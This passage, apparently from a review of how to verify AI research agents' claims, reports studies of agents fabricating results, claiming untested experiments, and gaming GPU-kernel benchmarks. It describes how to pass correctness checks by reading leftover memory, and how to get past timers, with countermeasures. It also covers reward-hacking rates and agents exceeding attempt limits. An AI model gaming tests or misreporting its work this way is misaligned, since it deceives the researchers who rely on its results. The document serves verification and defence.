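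An easy precaution is to have the agent's script insert each number into the paper directly from a labelled result file. The agent then cannot copy the wrong value while writing, and a checker can immediately find the source of every number.

### Earlier tests of research agents

Evidence of this problem goes back to the first systems that wrote whole papers. The best known is the AI Scientist, which Sakana AI introduced in 2024. It proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes up the results. Beel, Kan and Baumgart published an independent test of it in 2025. According to a summary by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the test found papers with made-up numerical results and experiments that did not support their stated conclusions. Another 2025 project, MLR-Bench, gave coding agents open-ended machine-learning research tasks. According to Lee and colleagues, it found fabricated or invalid results in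 roughly 80% of the tasks.

Some agents produce mismatched papers far more often than others. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) tested three coding agents, each of which wrote 39 papers on computer-science topics. Two of the researchers compared every paper with its code and outputs and found a mismatch in 77% of the papers by Kimi Code, 31% by Claude Code and 5% by Codex. These figures include mismatched settings as well as mismatched results, so they don't measure how often the agents invented numbers.

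Some of the numbers were invented. For one paper on adapting image classifiers to new conditions, Kimi Code had written the benchmark statistics directly into the code, and the program generated each "run's" results by drawing random values around them. A plain re-run would appear to confirm these results, and new seeds would even give a realistic spread. Reading the code immediately exposes the fabrication. Changing the test images would also expose it, because the scores would stay about the same.

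In another case, Claude Code claimed to have tested 87 benchmark programs, but its files supported only 20. Someone who re-ran the code might reproduce the results on those 20 and still have no evidence that the other 67 were tested.

Codex's mismatch rate was low partly because it attempted less. Zhang and colleagues judged that 41% of Codex's papers had too little experimental evidence, compared with 26% of Claude Code's and 82% of Kimi Code's. One Codex paper tested only one image model on one family of small images. Re-running the code under changed conditions is useful when an agent reports a narrow experiment accurately but leaves most of its claim untested.

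A reader who has only the paper is unlikely to notice these mismatches. An AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as its estimate for human submissions to a leading machine-learning conference (5.42). Three AI reviewers that could also read the code and logs scored the same papers 0.85 points lower. The reviewers and their instructions also differed, so access to the files may not explain the whole drop.

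### When nobody can repeat the run

A paper can be compared with its records only if those records are available, and only 38% of the systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed release seeds or execution traces (step-by-step records of a run). The AI Scientist is one that does. The share is similar without the chemistry and materials science systems (8 of the remaining 19). The survey recorded what was available but did not test whether any of the code still runs.

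The instructions in *Into the Unknown* required files such as training logs for each seed or a plan dated before the experiments. But Lee and colleagues report that 128 of the 135 submissions lacked some of the required files or had inadequate records.

A missing seed makes it much harder to catch a false number. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, as in the earlier example. Two honest single runs can then easily differ by several points, and 95% of such differences fall within

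1.96 × 3 × √2 = 8.3 points

A checker who gets 84.0% instead of the reported 92.0% cannot rule out chance without the original seed, software and hardware. If all three matched, the same code should give nearly the same score, and a difference of 8 points would be strong evidence that the code did not produce the reported number.

The software itself is often poorly specified. In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) asked three coding agents to write 100 programs each and list everything needed to run them. They then installed only the listed packages on a clean machine. Of the 300 programs, 205 (68.3%) ran without repair. Most failures came from errors in the code, such as wrong file paths, and fewer came from missing packages.

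Agents typically declared about 3 packages, but the programs that ran loaded 37 on average, because packages normally depend on others. If nobody records the versions of the other 34, a later installation may use different versions and produce different numbers. Saving a complete list of installed packages and their versions at the time of the run avoids this.

The 68.3% comes from general-purpose programs written by 2025 agents, so it does not apply directly to research code. The rate was 89.2% for Python and 44.0% for Java. Zhang and colleagues found that research agents write almost entirely in Python, so the Python rate is probably the better guide, although research code may have more complicated requirements than the tested programs.

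In *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (April 2026), Suwannik asked Claude Code to improve eleven published algorithms. The agent reported success on all eleven and said that one program ran 193 times faster. Suwannik accepted these results without running the code outside the agent's session, although a re-run was feasible. The paper describes the results as preliminary.

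An outside run would have been worthwhile for several reasons. The agent sometimes used the wrong dataset files or synthetic data without disclosing it. For a network-security algorithm, it could not obtain the original simulator, so it compared results from a simplified substitute with the published results from the original. In a graph-learning task, it made 38 attempts, despite a limit of 20, before it beat the published score, so a selection effect could well have contributed. Most of the checks would also have been quick, since Suwannik had mainly looked for algorithms whose published code could process two datasets within 30 seconds.

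## GPU programs whose claimed speed-ups vanished when measured again

AI agents have reported many false speed-ups, especially for GPU kernels. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics chip (GPU). AI models run the same few kernels over and over, so a faster kernel saves money, and several companies now use agents to write kernels. A speed-up is one of the easiest results to check, because a run often takes only milliseconds and the new program should give the same output as the old one.

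The usual test runs the new kernel and a trusted version, called the baseline, on the same random inputs and checks that their outputs agree to within a small tolerance for rounding. It then times both. If the baseline takes 6 milliseconds and the new kernel takes 2, the speed-up is 3×. A speed-up of 1× is no gain, and anything lower is a slowdown. The baseline usually comes from PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks.

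### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer. This agent system translates PyTorch operations into CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs, and then repeatedly rewrites the kernels to make them faster. Sakana claimed speed-ups of 10× to 100× on common operations (Halfacree, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). But *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52× on those 186.

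Outsiders soon re-ran the published kernels and found that one Sakana had reported as 150 times faster than PyTorch was about 3 times slower. The system had found a memory fault in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. By 24 February, Sakana had issued a statement acknowledging that this happened in "a number of cases" and that the system had also found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised and promised to revise the paper. The paper now says the problem occurred in "a small percentage of cases" and credits a Twitter user with helping to find the fault.

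Sakana had already thrown out early results in which the system reused answers from a previous PyTorch run, according to Halfacree's original article. The paper also describes testing the top kernels on a range of inputs and looking for trivial code. However, the team used the tasks from the public benchmark KernelBench unchanged, although the evaluation organisation METR had already filtered out a number of flawed ones.

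Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that preliminary results put the AI CUDA Engineer's actual speed-up closer to 10% to 100%, or 1.1× to 2×, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (September 2025), Lange, Sun and colleagues tested a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13× on all the tasks and 1.49× without the flawed ones. On the researchers' own stricter benchmark, the best kernels reached 2.5×.

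Both the system and the set of tasks had changed since February, so the 1.49× figure is not a re-measurement of the February kernels. It also depends on the filter, which removed nearly 90 of the 200 tasks, most of them because a language model judged the PyTorch baseline wasteful. A more lenient filter could give a different average.

Two of the kernels from flawed tasks show why running the same comparison again is not enough. The first multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, whose entries off the diagonal are all zero, and is 51 times faster than the PyTorch baseline. Its answer is correct, but the baseline does a full matrix multiplication, zeros included, while the kernel multiplies each row by one number. PyTorch can use the same shortcut, so a fair comparison would be with a PyTorch program that does. The February announcement also included diagonal matrices among its highlights,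 with a reported speed-up of about 57×.

The second kernel is 124 times faster than its baseline. The task ends by averaging many values into one and applying softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. The softmax of a single number is always 1, so the correct output never depends on the input, and the kernel had this 1 written into its code. New random inputs would not expose the shortcut, so fixing the problem requires changing the task.

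### How a program that does no work can pass

Some kernels pass without computing anything. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark, lists this among the common tricks. It can work as follows:

1. The test program runs the PyTorch version, which writes the correct answer to memory.
2. The test program releases that memory without erasing it.
3. The new kernel requests space for its output and gets the same piece of memory.
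4. The kernel does nothing.
5. The test program reads the old answer, accepts it as the kernel's output and records a time close to zero.

New random inputs don't expose this trick either, because PyTorch has just computed the correct answer for them and left it in memory. Erasing that memory or running the kernel before the PyTorch version does expose it, so different tricks need different changes to the test.

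| Change | Kernel it exposes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New random inputs | Returns a saved answer | Old answers left in memory, tasks with a constant answer |
| Other input sizes | Is correct or fast only at the tested size | Tricks that work at any size |
| Cleared memory | Does nothing and leaves an old answer in place | Answers saved somewhere else |
| Repeated runs on the same input | Returns whatever happens to be in memory | A wrong answer that is always the same |
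| An independent timer | Hides work from the timer or tampers with it | Wrong answers |
| Comparison with the hardware's limit | Finishes sooner than the chip could do the work | Tricks that save only a little time |

*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes agents that reported speed-ups of over 1000× on one operation used in large language models. The test program had reused its inputs, so a GPU program could return a saved result instead of computing a new one. KernelBench v0.1 has an option, off by default, to draw inputs from several probability distributions, because inputs from a standard normal distribution can miss numerical bugs.

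Dozens of the original KernelBench tasks took only microseconds, and much of that time was spent starting a kernel. Suppose a task takes 0.013 milliseconds, 0.010 of which is spent starting the kernel. A kernel that does the remaining work twice as fast takes 0.0115 milliseconds, so its speed-up appears to be only 1.13×. The Stanford lab enlarged these tasks so that they took between 1 and 15 milliseconds. The ReLU task, which replaces negative numbers with zero, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

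NVIDIA's benchmark *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) often uses about 16 input sizes per problem. It also fixes the chip's clock speed, clears its cache (a small, fast memory that may still hold data from the last run) and runs each kernel in a separate process. When the team ran their own agent on these problems, they flagged 14.5% of the agent's submissions for gaming the test.

A GPU can process several queues of tasks, called streams, at once. If a kernel puts its work on one stream while the timer measures another, the timer stops before the work is finished. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) addresses this by running the kernel inside a complete AI system and measuring how quickly the system produces text. Work on another stream then either delays the text or makes it wrong. The timer runs in a separate process, where the kernel cannot alter it.

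**The hardware's limit.** A chip can do only so many calculations and move only so much data per second. A kernel therefore cannot finish sooner than

minimum time = the larger of (calculations ÷ peak calculation rate) and (data moved ÷ peak data rate)

The Stanford lab calculates the shortest possible time for multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an NVIDIA H100. The task takes 2 × 4096³, or about 137 billion, calculations, and the chip can do about 990 trillion per second, which gives 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds, which is shorter, so the limit is 0.138 milliseconds. A faster measured time means something is wrong with the kernel or the test.

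The speed limit has to be calculated for the method the kernel uses. The diagonal-matrix kernel can legitimately beat the limit for ordinary multiplication because it does far fewer calculations. The limit also depends on numerical precision, since chips process shorter numbers faster. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used limits for 16-bit arithmetic even though its tasks had 32-bit inputs and outputs, and flagged only kernels that were more than 10% faster than the limit. This check misses cheats that are slow enough to stay within the limit, so it works best alongside the others.

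### A false speed-up of 104× in 2026

A kernel can get past several checks at once. *Case Study* (January 2026), by Wafer, a company that builds kernel-writing agents, describes a kernel that appeared to be 104 times faster than PyTorch. It ran on AMD's MI300X chip and combined three operations, the last of which was a softmax.

The kernel requested 65,792 bytes of fast on-chip memory, 256 more than the chip allows. The version of AMD's software in use reported no error. The kernel launched, produced meaningless numbers and finished in 0.020 milliseconds.

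The kernel's output passed the correctness check because the tolerance was too loose. The softmax divided a total of 1 among 16,384 outputs, so a typical correct value was about 0.00006, while the check accepted errors of up to 0.001. A kernel that returned only zeros would probably have passed too.

Wafer's staff became suspicious because the kernel's time was too short for the arithmetic involved. The kernel passed their existing checks again, but it crashed immediately on a newer version of AMD's software.

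The company then added a check that runs a kernel several times on identical inputs, with the same seed, and requires exactly the same output every time. The faulty kernel fails this check, even on the older software, because the contents of the memory it wrongly uses change between runs. Wafer's test program already ran each kernel several times to compare timings, but it discarded the outputs. The new check would not catch a kernel that always returned zeros, but a tolerance suited to the size of the correct values would.

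### Speed-ups that did not carry over to training

Even a kernel that passes all these checks may be of little use in practice. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a workshop paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, measured how often this happens. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) reprinted it in *SpecBench*. Reward hacking means raising a measured score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure.

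The researchers gave agents 43 KernelBench tasks. In each run, an agent had 100 steps to edit a kernel, test it and build on the versions that scored well. The agent saw only a proxy score, the speed-up of the kernel on its own. The researchers then used the finished kernel to train a complete AI model and measured the training speed. They counted a result as reward hacking if the proxy speed-up was above 1× but training was no faster or failed to run.

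They also used ten problems from ALE-Bench, a set of difficult scheduling, packing and similar puzzles. On these problems, the agent saw its score on some of the test cases, and the hidden score covered the full set. The table shows the share of each model's results that counted as reward hacking, averaged over three trials.

| Model | GPU kernels | ALE-Bench puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
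| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude-Opus-4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

Across all versions of the experiment, the rates were 73.8% for kernels and 46.8% for puzzles. The puzzle rates for individual models are imprecise because there were only ten problems, and Gemini's has a margin of error of ±19 points. GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate on kernels and the highest on puzzles, so the results don't support a general ranking of the models.

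More searching made the problem worse. The share of kernel tasks with a proxy gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents find most of the real improvements early and that later steps increasingly favour changes that help only the proxy. The selection effect would also widen the gap, as would a pattern reported in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, where agents that had gamed the test once tended to reuse the trick in later attempts.

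Asking the agents to look for their own reward hacking had mixed results. In some versions of the experiment, the model occasionally reviewed its past attempts and judged whether it was exploiting the test. Without reviews, the reward hacking rate on kernel tasks was 78.5%. It was 81.6% when each step had a 10% chance of triggering a review, 61.5% with a 15% chance, and 79.9% with a 20% chance. There is no obvious reason why only the 15% chance should work, so the drop may be partly noise. A review after every new best score lowered the kernel rate to 59.1% but raised the rate on puzzle tasks from 44.1% to 64.8%.

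These rates do not measure how often the agents cheated. Suppose an operation takes up 2% of training time and an honest kernel makes it twice as fast. The speed-up for training as a whole is

1 ÷ (0.98 + 0.02 ÷ 2) = 1.01×

If measured training speeds vary by 2% between runs, the measured speed-up will often be below 1×, and the study will count the kernel as reward hacking. The study also counts kernels that can run a model but cannot compute the gradients (the quantities used to adjust the model's weights) that training requires, even though such a kernel may be good enough for someone who only wants to run the model. The study therefore gives good evidence that a kernel's speed-up in isolation is a poor guide to its value in training, but weaker evidence about why.

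An appendix to *SpecBench* gives a clear example of a gap between basic and hidden test scores that did not come from gaming the benchmark. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler (a program that turns C code into runnable software) that Claude had written under human supervision. Its developers had not used the benchmark. The compiler passed 97.8% of the basic tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, mainly because it failed to reject invalid programs. The test suite used to develop it had contained only valid programs.

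A later paper, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), found that the rate of reward hacking fell as agents repeatedly rewrote the software around their language model. The researchers used a numerical grade to choose which versions to keep. They then measured reward hacking on KernelBench tasks not used in the selection, with the same kind of comparison as Zhao and colleagues. The results do not show which rewrites caused the decline.

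### Specialised kernels and false alarms

Lange, Sun and colleagues re-timed some of their kernels at input sizes the agents had not optimised for. Kernels for two simple operations got slower relative to PyTorch, while a kernel for a block of ResNet, an image-recognition network, kept its advantage. A kernel that is fast at only one size can still be useful to a company that always runs its model on inputs of that size. Its speed-up should then be reported as "1.8× at this size on this chip" instead of "1.8×", and a checker should test it with new random values at that size. The kernel should also reject other sizes or pass them to PyTorch, even if that is slower, rather than risk returning a wrong answer.

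Automatic checks also flag honest programs. *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish*, a blog post, describes an attempt at METR's public kernel-writing challenge. The author changed a routine setting that affects how a kernel fetches data from memory. The kernel passed the correctness tests, and the AI reviewer called it legitimate in its written comments, but the system still labelled it as reward hacking and kept it off the leaderboard. The change had not made the kernel faster. It processed about 423,000 elements per second, compared with about 430,000 for the author's first version. This is one person's account of one system, and the cause may have been a simple bug.

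Wafer's check for identical outputs could also flag correct kernels. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. Some correct kernels add numbers in whatever order the chip finishes computing them, so their outputs differ slightly from run to run. A checker who sees such a difference should look at its size and read the code before rejecting the kernel.

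## Testing a research claim against properties declared in advance

A checker can test a new GPU kernel on any input by comparing its output with PyTorch's. Most research code has no trusted version to compare with, so if a checker changes the input, nobody knows what the output should be. Software testers call this the oracle problem.

In *Metamorphic Testing* (1998), Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed checking a relation between two outputs instead of checking either output alone. Suppose a program calculates sines and the tester has no table of correct values. Since sin x = sin(π − x), the program should give the same result for 1.234 and for π − 1.234, which is about 1.908. A program that treats these inputs as degrees instead of radians returns 0.0215 and 0.0333. These results differ, so the tester can tell that the program is wrong without knowing the true value, 0.944. Matching results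 would not show that the program is correct, since a program that always returns 0 also satisfies the relation.

A relation can also be wrong for the task. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, a program finds the shortest route through a network. Swapping the start and the destination should leave the distance unchanged, and this test exposes a bug in their sample program. But if some links run only one way, the two distances can differ, and the test would then reject a correct program.

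### Shuffling the labels

Some relations for machine learning check only the programming. *Fault Detection Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations Developed for Testing Supervised Classifiers* (2019) includes a simple one: reordering the columns of the data should not change a classifier's predictions. A claim that one method beats another needs a relation about the gain. For the spam filter, a checker could do the following:

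1. Randomly reassign the labels "spam" and "not spam" among the training messages.
2. Retrain the new filter and the baseline on the shuffled labels, changing nothing else.
3. Score both filters on the test messages, using the real labels.

The training labels now contain no information about spam. If half of the test messages are spam, both filters should score about 50%, and the gain should fall to about zero.

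*PRAISE* (2026), a workflow for scientists who don't program, recommends shuffling when a score is higher than expected. The score it uses is AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. A score clearly above 0.5 after shuffling points to leaked answers or a faulty evaluation. In *The Model's Tell* (2026), classifiers that detect attempts to extract a language model's hidden instructions passed this check, with shuffled scores between 0.500 and 0.523 across five models.

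A single shuffle of the labels can score above 0.5 by chance, so *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026) repeats the shuffle many times. The share of shuffles that score at least as well as the real labels is a p-value for the real score. If only 20 arrangements of the labels are possible, this p-value cannot be lower than 0.05.

How the checker shuffles the labels also matters. Suppose again that 200 of the 1,000 test messages are also in the training data. The procedure above would miss this leak, because the filter would memorise the shuffled labels for those messages and still score about 50%. To expose the leak, the checker has to give both copies of a message the same new label and score the filter against the new labels. The filter then gets the 200 copies and about half of the other 800 messages right, for a score of about 60%.

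Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, found a leak of this kind in studies that diagnose Parkinson's disease from smartphone data. One dataset had voice recordings from 22 people, half of them with the disease, and at least 100 recordings per person. Dividing such recordings at random puts every person in both the training and the test data. The team shuffled the diagnoses between people, giving all of one person's recordings the same label. The classifier still reached an AUC of about 0.95, no worse than with the real diagnoses, so it had mostly learned to recognise people by their voices. A classifier based on how people tapped the screen also recognised individuals, but it did better with the real diagnoses than with shuffled ones, so it had learned something about the disease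 too.

Shuffling the labels recording by recording would have hidden the problem, because it also breaks the link between each person and their label. In an earlier paper, *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017), the team simulated data in which the disease had no effect. The classifier scored 0.80 with the real labels and typically 0.77 when the team shuffled them person by person. Keeping each person's data entirely in either the training or the test set reduced the score with the real labels to 0.57.

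A claim can still be true even if the score supporting it was affected by a leak. In *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, the researchers trained a classifier only to recognise people from brain recordings. By looking up the diagnosis of each person it recognised, they could perfectly identify who had depression. But when no person's recordings were in both the training and test sets, a classifier trained on the diagnoses still had an AUC of 0.959.

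Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, argue that a control such as shuffling must cover the whole analysis, including the choice of which result to report. In their illustrative numbers, an analysis looks convincing 90% of the time if the effect is real and 2% of the time if it is not. A convincing result is then 45 times as likely with a real effect as without one. If an agent tries 20 independent analyses and reports the best, the chance of a convincing result without any effect rises to

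1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%

and a convincing result is only about three times as likely with a real effect. A checker who shuffles the labels and repeats only the winning analysis would measure the 2%. To measure the 33%, the checker has to repeat the agent's entire search on shuffled data.

### How ARATest turns a claim into a test

Label shuffling tests one common property. In October 2026, *From Prose to Properties* introduced ARATest, a tool for testing others. A researcher or an agent declares the property that a particular claim implies, and ARATest tests it automatically.

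ARATest works on agent-native research artifacts, a format that Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) proposed in *The Last Human-Written Paper* as a replacement for the prose paper. Each artifact is a folder with four parts: the claims and experiment plans, the code, a history of what the researchers tried (including failures), and the raw results. Every claim links to the results that support it. The format is meant to keep details that papers leave out. Liu and colleagues checked 23 machine-learning papers against 8,921 requirements for reproducing them and found that the papers fully specified only 45.4%. Because the parts are stored separately, a checker can also give an agent the code but withhold the expected results, so that the agent cannot copy them.

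One of ARATest's example claims comes from a paper about predicting how well image classifiers will do on unfamiliar images. The paper compares two predictors, ordinary accuracy and LCA distance, which reflects how far a wrong answer is from the right one in a tree of categories. It claims that LCA distance is the better predictor on four named datasets. The table shows how strongly each predictor correlates with accuracy on the unfamiliar images.

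| Dataset | LCA distance | Ordinary accuracy | Covered by the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-S | 0.903 | 0.275 | Yes |
| ImageNet-R | 0.883 | 0.140 | Yes |
| ImageNet-A | 0.839 | 0.094 | Yes |
| ObjectNet | 0.956 | 0.522 | Yes |
| ImageNet-v2 | 0.582 | 0.980 | No |

The declaration states which cases count (the four datasets), which quantities to compare (the two correlations) and the rule (LCA distance must be higher every time). An AI model may write the declaration, but ordinary code applies it, so the same evidence always gives the same verdict. For a claim about every case, the verdicts mean:

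- **Violation:** at least one covered case fails.
- **Inconclusive:** no case fails, but the evidence cannot decide at least one of them.
- **Pass:** every case that ARATest checked satisfies the rule.

This claim passes, and ARATest reports ImageNet-v2 as a known exception. If the claim had been about unfamiliar images in general, the ImageNet-v2 result would have counted against it. A single failing case shows a violation, so testing one more case can overturn a pass.

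ARATest can apply a declaration to stored results or to new runs of the authors' code. For new runs, an AI agent first repeats the original experiment and stops if it cannot reproduce the published value. ARATest then locks the plan. The agent changes only what the plan allows, such as the seed, the order of the data or one setting, and also runs controls with known outcomes. ARATest then applies the declared rule to the measurements. It treats a failure in a new run as a reason to investigate, since the agent may have set up the experiment incorrectly.

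### What the tests found

The researchers tried to test all 243 claims in 33 artifacts, most of them from published machine-learning papers. One AI agent wrote the declarations and another reviewed them. ARATest could fully test 54 claims, of which 32 passed, 8 showed violations and 14 were inconclusive. Most of the other 189 needed a different method, such as a mathematical proof, or had no clear meaning. The researchers used these same claims to design the tool's set of properties, so the set may cover a smaller share of the claims in new papers.

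Two violations exposed errors in papers, which their authors confirmed. One paper said that APT, a method for shrinking and adapting language models, trained 8.4 times faster than a rival on one model and 8.2 times faster on another, but its table gave 8.66 and 9.33. The other claimed gains of 3.14 and 0.97 points on two sets of maths problems, while its table gave averages of 2.44 and 0.91. Neither error reverses a finding. Two more violations were smaller mismatches in the source material. The remaining four came from the artifacts, and in one of these the conversion software had swapped two column headings.

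Rounding caused half of the inconclusive verdicts. One paper reported a gain of 21.8 points, from 57.3 to 79.1. Each score could be off by up to 0.05, so the true gain could be anywhere from 21.7 to 21.9, which is wider than the range that rounds to 21.8 (21.75 to 21.85).

The researchers planted 553 errors in the results tables of two papers, for example by swapping the scores of the method and the baseline. They gave ARATest and two AI judges the same declared properties and the same numbers. Both judges used GPT-6-Luna, and one also had a calculator.

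| Checker | Planted errors found (of 553) | Correct verdicts (of 504) | Seconds per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARATest | 553 | 504 | 1.7 |
| AI judge | 342 | 458 | 15.1 |
| AI judge with calculator | 319 | 385 | 16.8 |

None of the checkers raised a false alarm, but only 19 cases had no violation. A judge that always answered "violation" would have been right in 96% of the 504 cases, so the verdict column is a poor measure of skill. The error column exaggerates the judges' weakness because it counts any answer that didn't identify the planted error as a miss. In 127 of its 211 misses, the judge without a calculator correctly rejected the claim because of a different failure in the table. The other judge rarely used its calculator, and often hit a length limit when it did.

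ARATest's perfect score assumes that someone has already stated each property correctly.

The researchers ran six tests on code from two papers. MMD-FUSE is a statistical test for whether two sets of data come from different sources. Simformer estimates which simulator settings could have produced observed data. Simformer's score is how often a classifier can tell its estimates from reference estimates, so lower is better and 0.5 is ideal.

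| Program | What changed | Result | Allowed range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD-FUSE | Seed | Reports a difference 20.75% of the time | 13% to 23% | Pass |
| MMD-FUSE | Order of the data | 18.5% | 13% to 23% | Pass |
| MMD-FUSE | Data with no real difference | 5.25% | 2% to 8.5% | Pass |
| MMD-FUSE | A setting called temperature | 4.15 points lower | Within 5 points | Inconclusive |
| Simformer | Seed | 0.603 and 0.592 | Average of 0.581 to 0.641 | Pass |
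| Simformer | Order of the data | 0.013 and 0.018 higher | None set | Inconclusive |

The seed test on MMD-FUSE used a form of label shuffling as a control. The agent pooled the two sets of data and split them again at random, which removed any real difference between them. The rate fell from 20.75% to 7.5%, so the experiment could detect when an effect was missing.

The temperature test showed that the temperature in the MMD-FUSE paper differs from the one in its released code. Using the paper's value lowered the rate by 4.15 points, with a 95% interval of 3.0 to 5.3. The change is real, but the interval extends past the 5-point limit, so the test could not establish that the two versions are equivalent.

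Of the six candidate programs, only these two met the researchers' conditions, which included reproducing a published value. A larger trial, in which agents worked without human review, mostly failed for practical reasons. Only 7 of 60 scheduled runs produced complete reports, and these gave six passes and five inconclusive verdicts. On MMD-FUSE, three of the four batches that passed reused the original seed or data order, so they were effectively plain re-runs.

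### Who chooses the property

The agent that writes the declaration can make the test too easy. When the researchers restricted ARATest to its basic set of properties, the AI reviewer accepted only 18 of the agent's 24 declarations. Some of the rejected declarations had changed the claim, for example by replacing a rounded ratio with an inequality. If a declaration had said "at least 8.4 times faster" instead of "8.4 times faster", the test would have missed the error in APT's claim, because the actual figure was 8.66. A loose tolerance can also let errors through. In a sample of 24 planted errors, ARATest found all 24 with a tolerance of 0.005, 12 with 0.01 and 6 with 0.02.

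A property that is stricter than the claim can refute something nobody claimed, as would happen if LCA distance were required to win on ImageNet-v2. One MMD-FUSE seed gave a rate of 23.5%, which is outside the allowed range, but the declared property applied to the average over seeds. Two of the eight violations on stored results occurred because the conversion software had turned a cautious claim into a strict one.

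Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, tested neural networks that imitate simulations of flowing fluids. Renumbering the points in the simulation should not change the flow, and it didn't, but this test caught none of ten planted faults. A rule that assumes constant density suited one simulation but not another, in which air was compressed around a wing. Before using a property, Li and colleagues therefore check that it applies to the case and that its tolerance is larger than the numerical error of the measurement.

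*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) describes optimisation as a rare field in which mathematics supplies valid relations, and notes that elsewhere people guess them or extract them from data. Language models can propose relations quickly, but *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that plausible proposals may be logically invalid and recommends that human experts review them. Human experts did not review ARATest's declarations. The only human check on its findings was the two papers' authors confirming their errors, and the researchers say that a pass does not certify a claim.

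In ARATest, the research agent is meant to write the declaration when it states the claim. By then the agent has usually seen its results, so it could leave out the cases that went badly. The declaration records which cases it covers, but a reviewer may not notice which are missing. It would be safer for the person who commissions the work to write the property before the experiments begin. For the spam filter, the property could require a gain of at least 2 points on next month's mail, counting every message, including any that crash the filter.

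## A particle-detector result that failed at a different distance

An agent can report correct numbers from working code and still explain them wrongly. A wrong explanation may predict the right result under the conditions where the agent found it, so the error appears only when someone changes those conditions. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026) describes several such cases in a physics simulation where agents had to tell two kinds of particle apart.

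### The task

The simulation sends muons or electrons through glacial ice, one at a time, past a single light detector. Each particle produces a flash of light, and the detector records when each photon (particle of light) arrives. The agent has to find out whether these arrival times can distinguish muons from electrons at distances of 10 to 25 metres.

A muon travels in a straight line and gives off light at a fixed angle, so only a short stretch of its path sends light directly to the detector. That light arrives within a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second), followed by a small amount of scattered light and light from secondary particles. An electron sets off a compact shower of particles, whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. The share of photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first one is therefore higher for muons, which makes it a good way to tell the two apart.

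Eulig ran 28 episodes, each a separate attempt by one agent. Claude Opus 4.6 made 20 attempts, five with each of four prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each made one attempt per prompt. Each simulation run covered 50 particles of one kind at one distance. The last two columns count the episodes with a right result and a wrong explanation.

| Prompt | What the agent received | Claude | Gemini |
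|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | The research question and the simulator | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Five steps | The question and a procedure that included challenging its own conclusions | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Answer supplied | The one-nanosecond measure and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Misleading background | Two candidate measures and a false claim that electrons produce more early light | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

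In seven episodes, the agent's method reproduced the claimed result on the agent's own data, but the explanation contradicted those data or covered distances they did not support. In another episode, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed almost complete separation at 10 metres, but recomputing its result gave an AUC of 0.56, close to guessing. Re-running the code unchanged would have exposed that error but not the problems in the other seven.

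None of the five Claude agents with the open-ended prompt chose the one-nanosecond measure, while all five that received the measure used it correctly. The zero for Claude in the five-step row is less impressive than it looks, because four of those agents tried only windows of 5 nanoseconds or more, which are too wide to isolate the muon's first burst. All four then gave up on timing, and three counted photons instead.

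### A timing measure that depended on the number of photons

Three of the open-ended Claude agents made the same mistake. Each calculated the share of photons that arrived in the first 20 to 25% of the time between an event's first and last photons. The table compares this measure with the fixed one-nanosecond window on the same events.

| Measure | Distance | Electrons | Muons |
|---|---|---|---|
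| First part of the event's own time range | 10 m | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| First part of the event's own time range | 25 m | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| First nanosecond | 10 m | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| First nanosecond | 17 m | 0.14 | 0.28 |

The agents concluded that the electron's compact shower produces a sharper initial burst of light, but the fixed window shows the opposite. Repeating the simulation at 10 metres would not reveal the mistake, because the gap between 0.92 and 0.69 is real and would appear again. At 25 metres the gap is zero, so if the gap is treated as the gain, none of the gain is retained.

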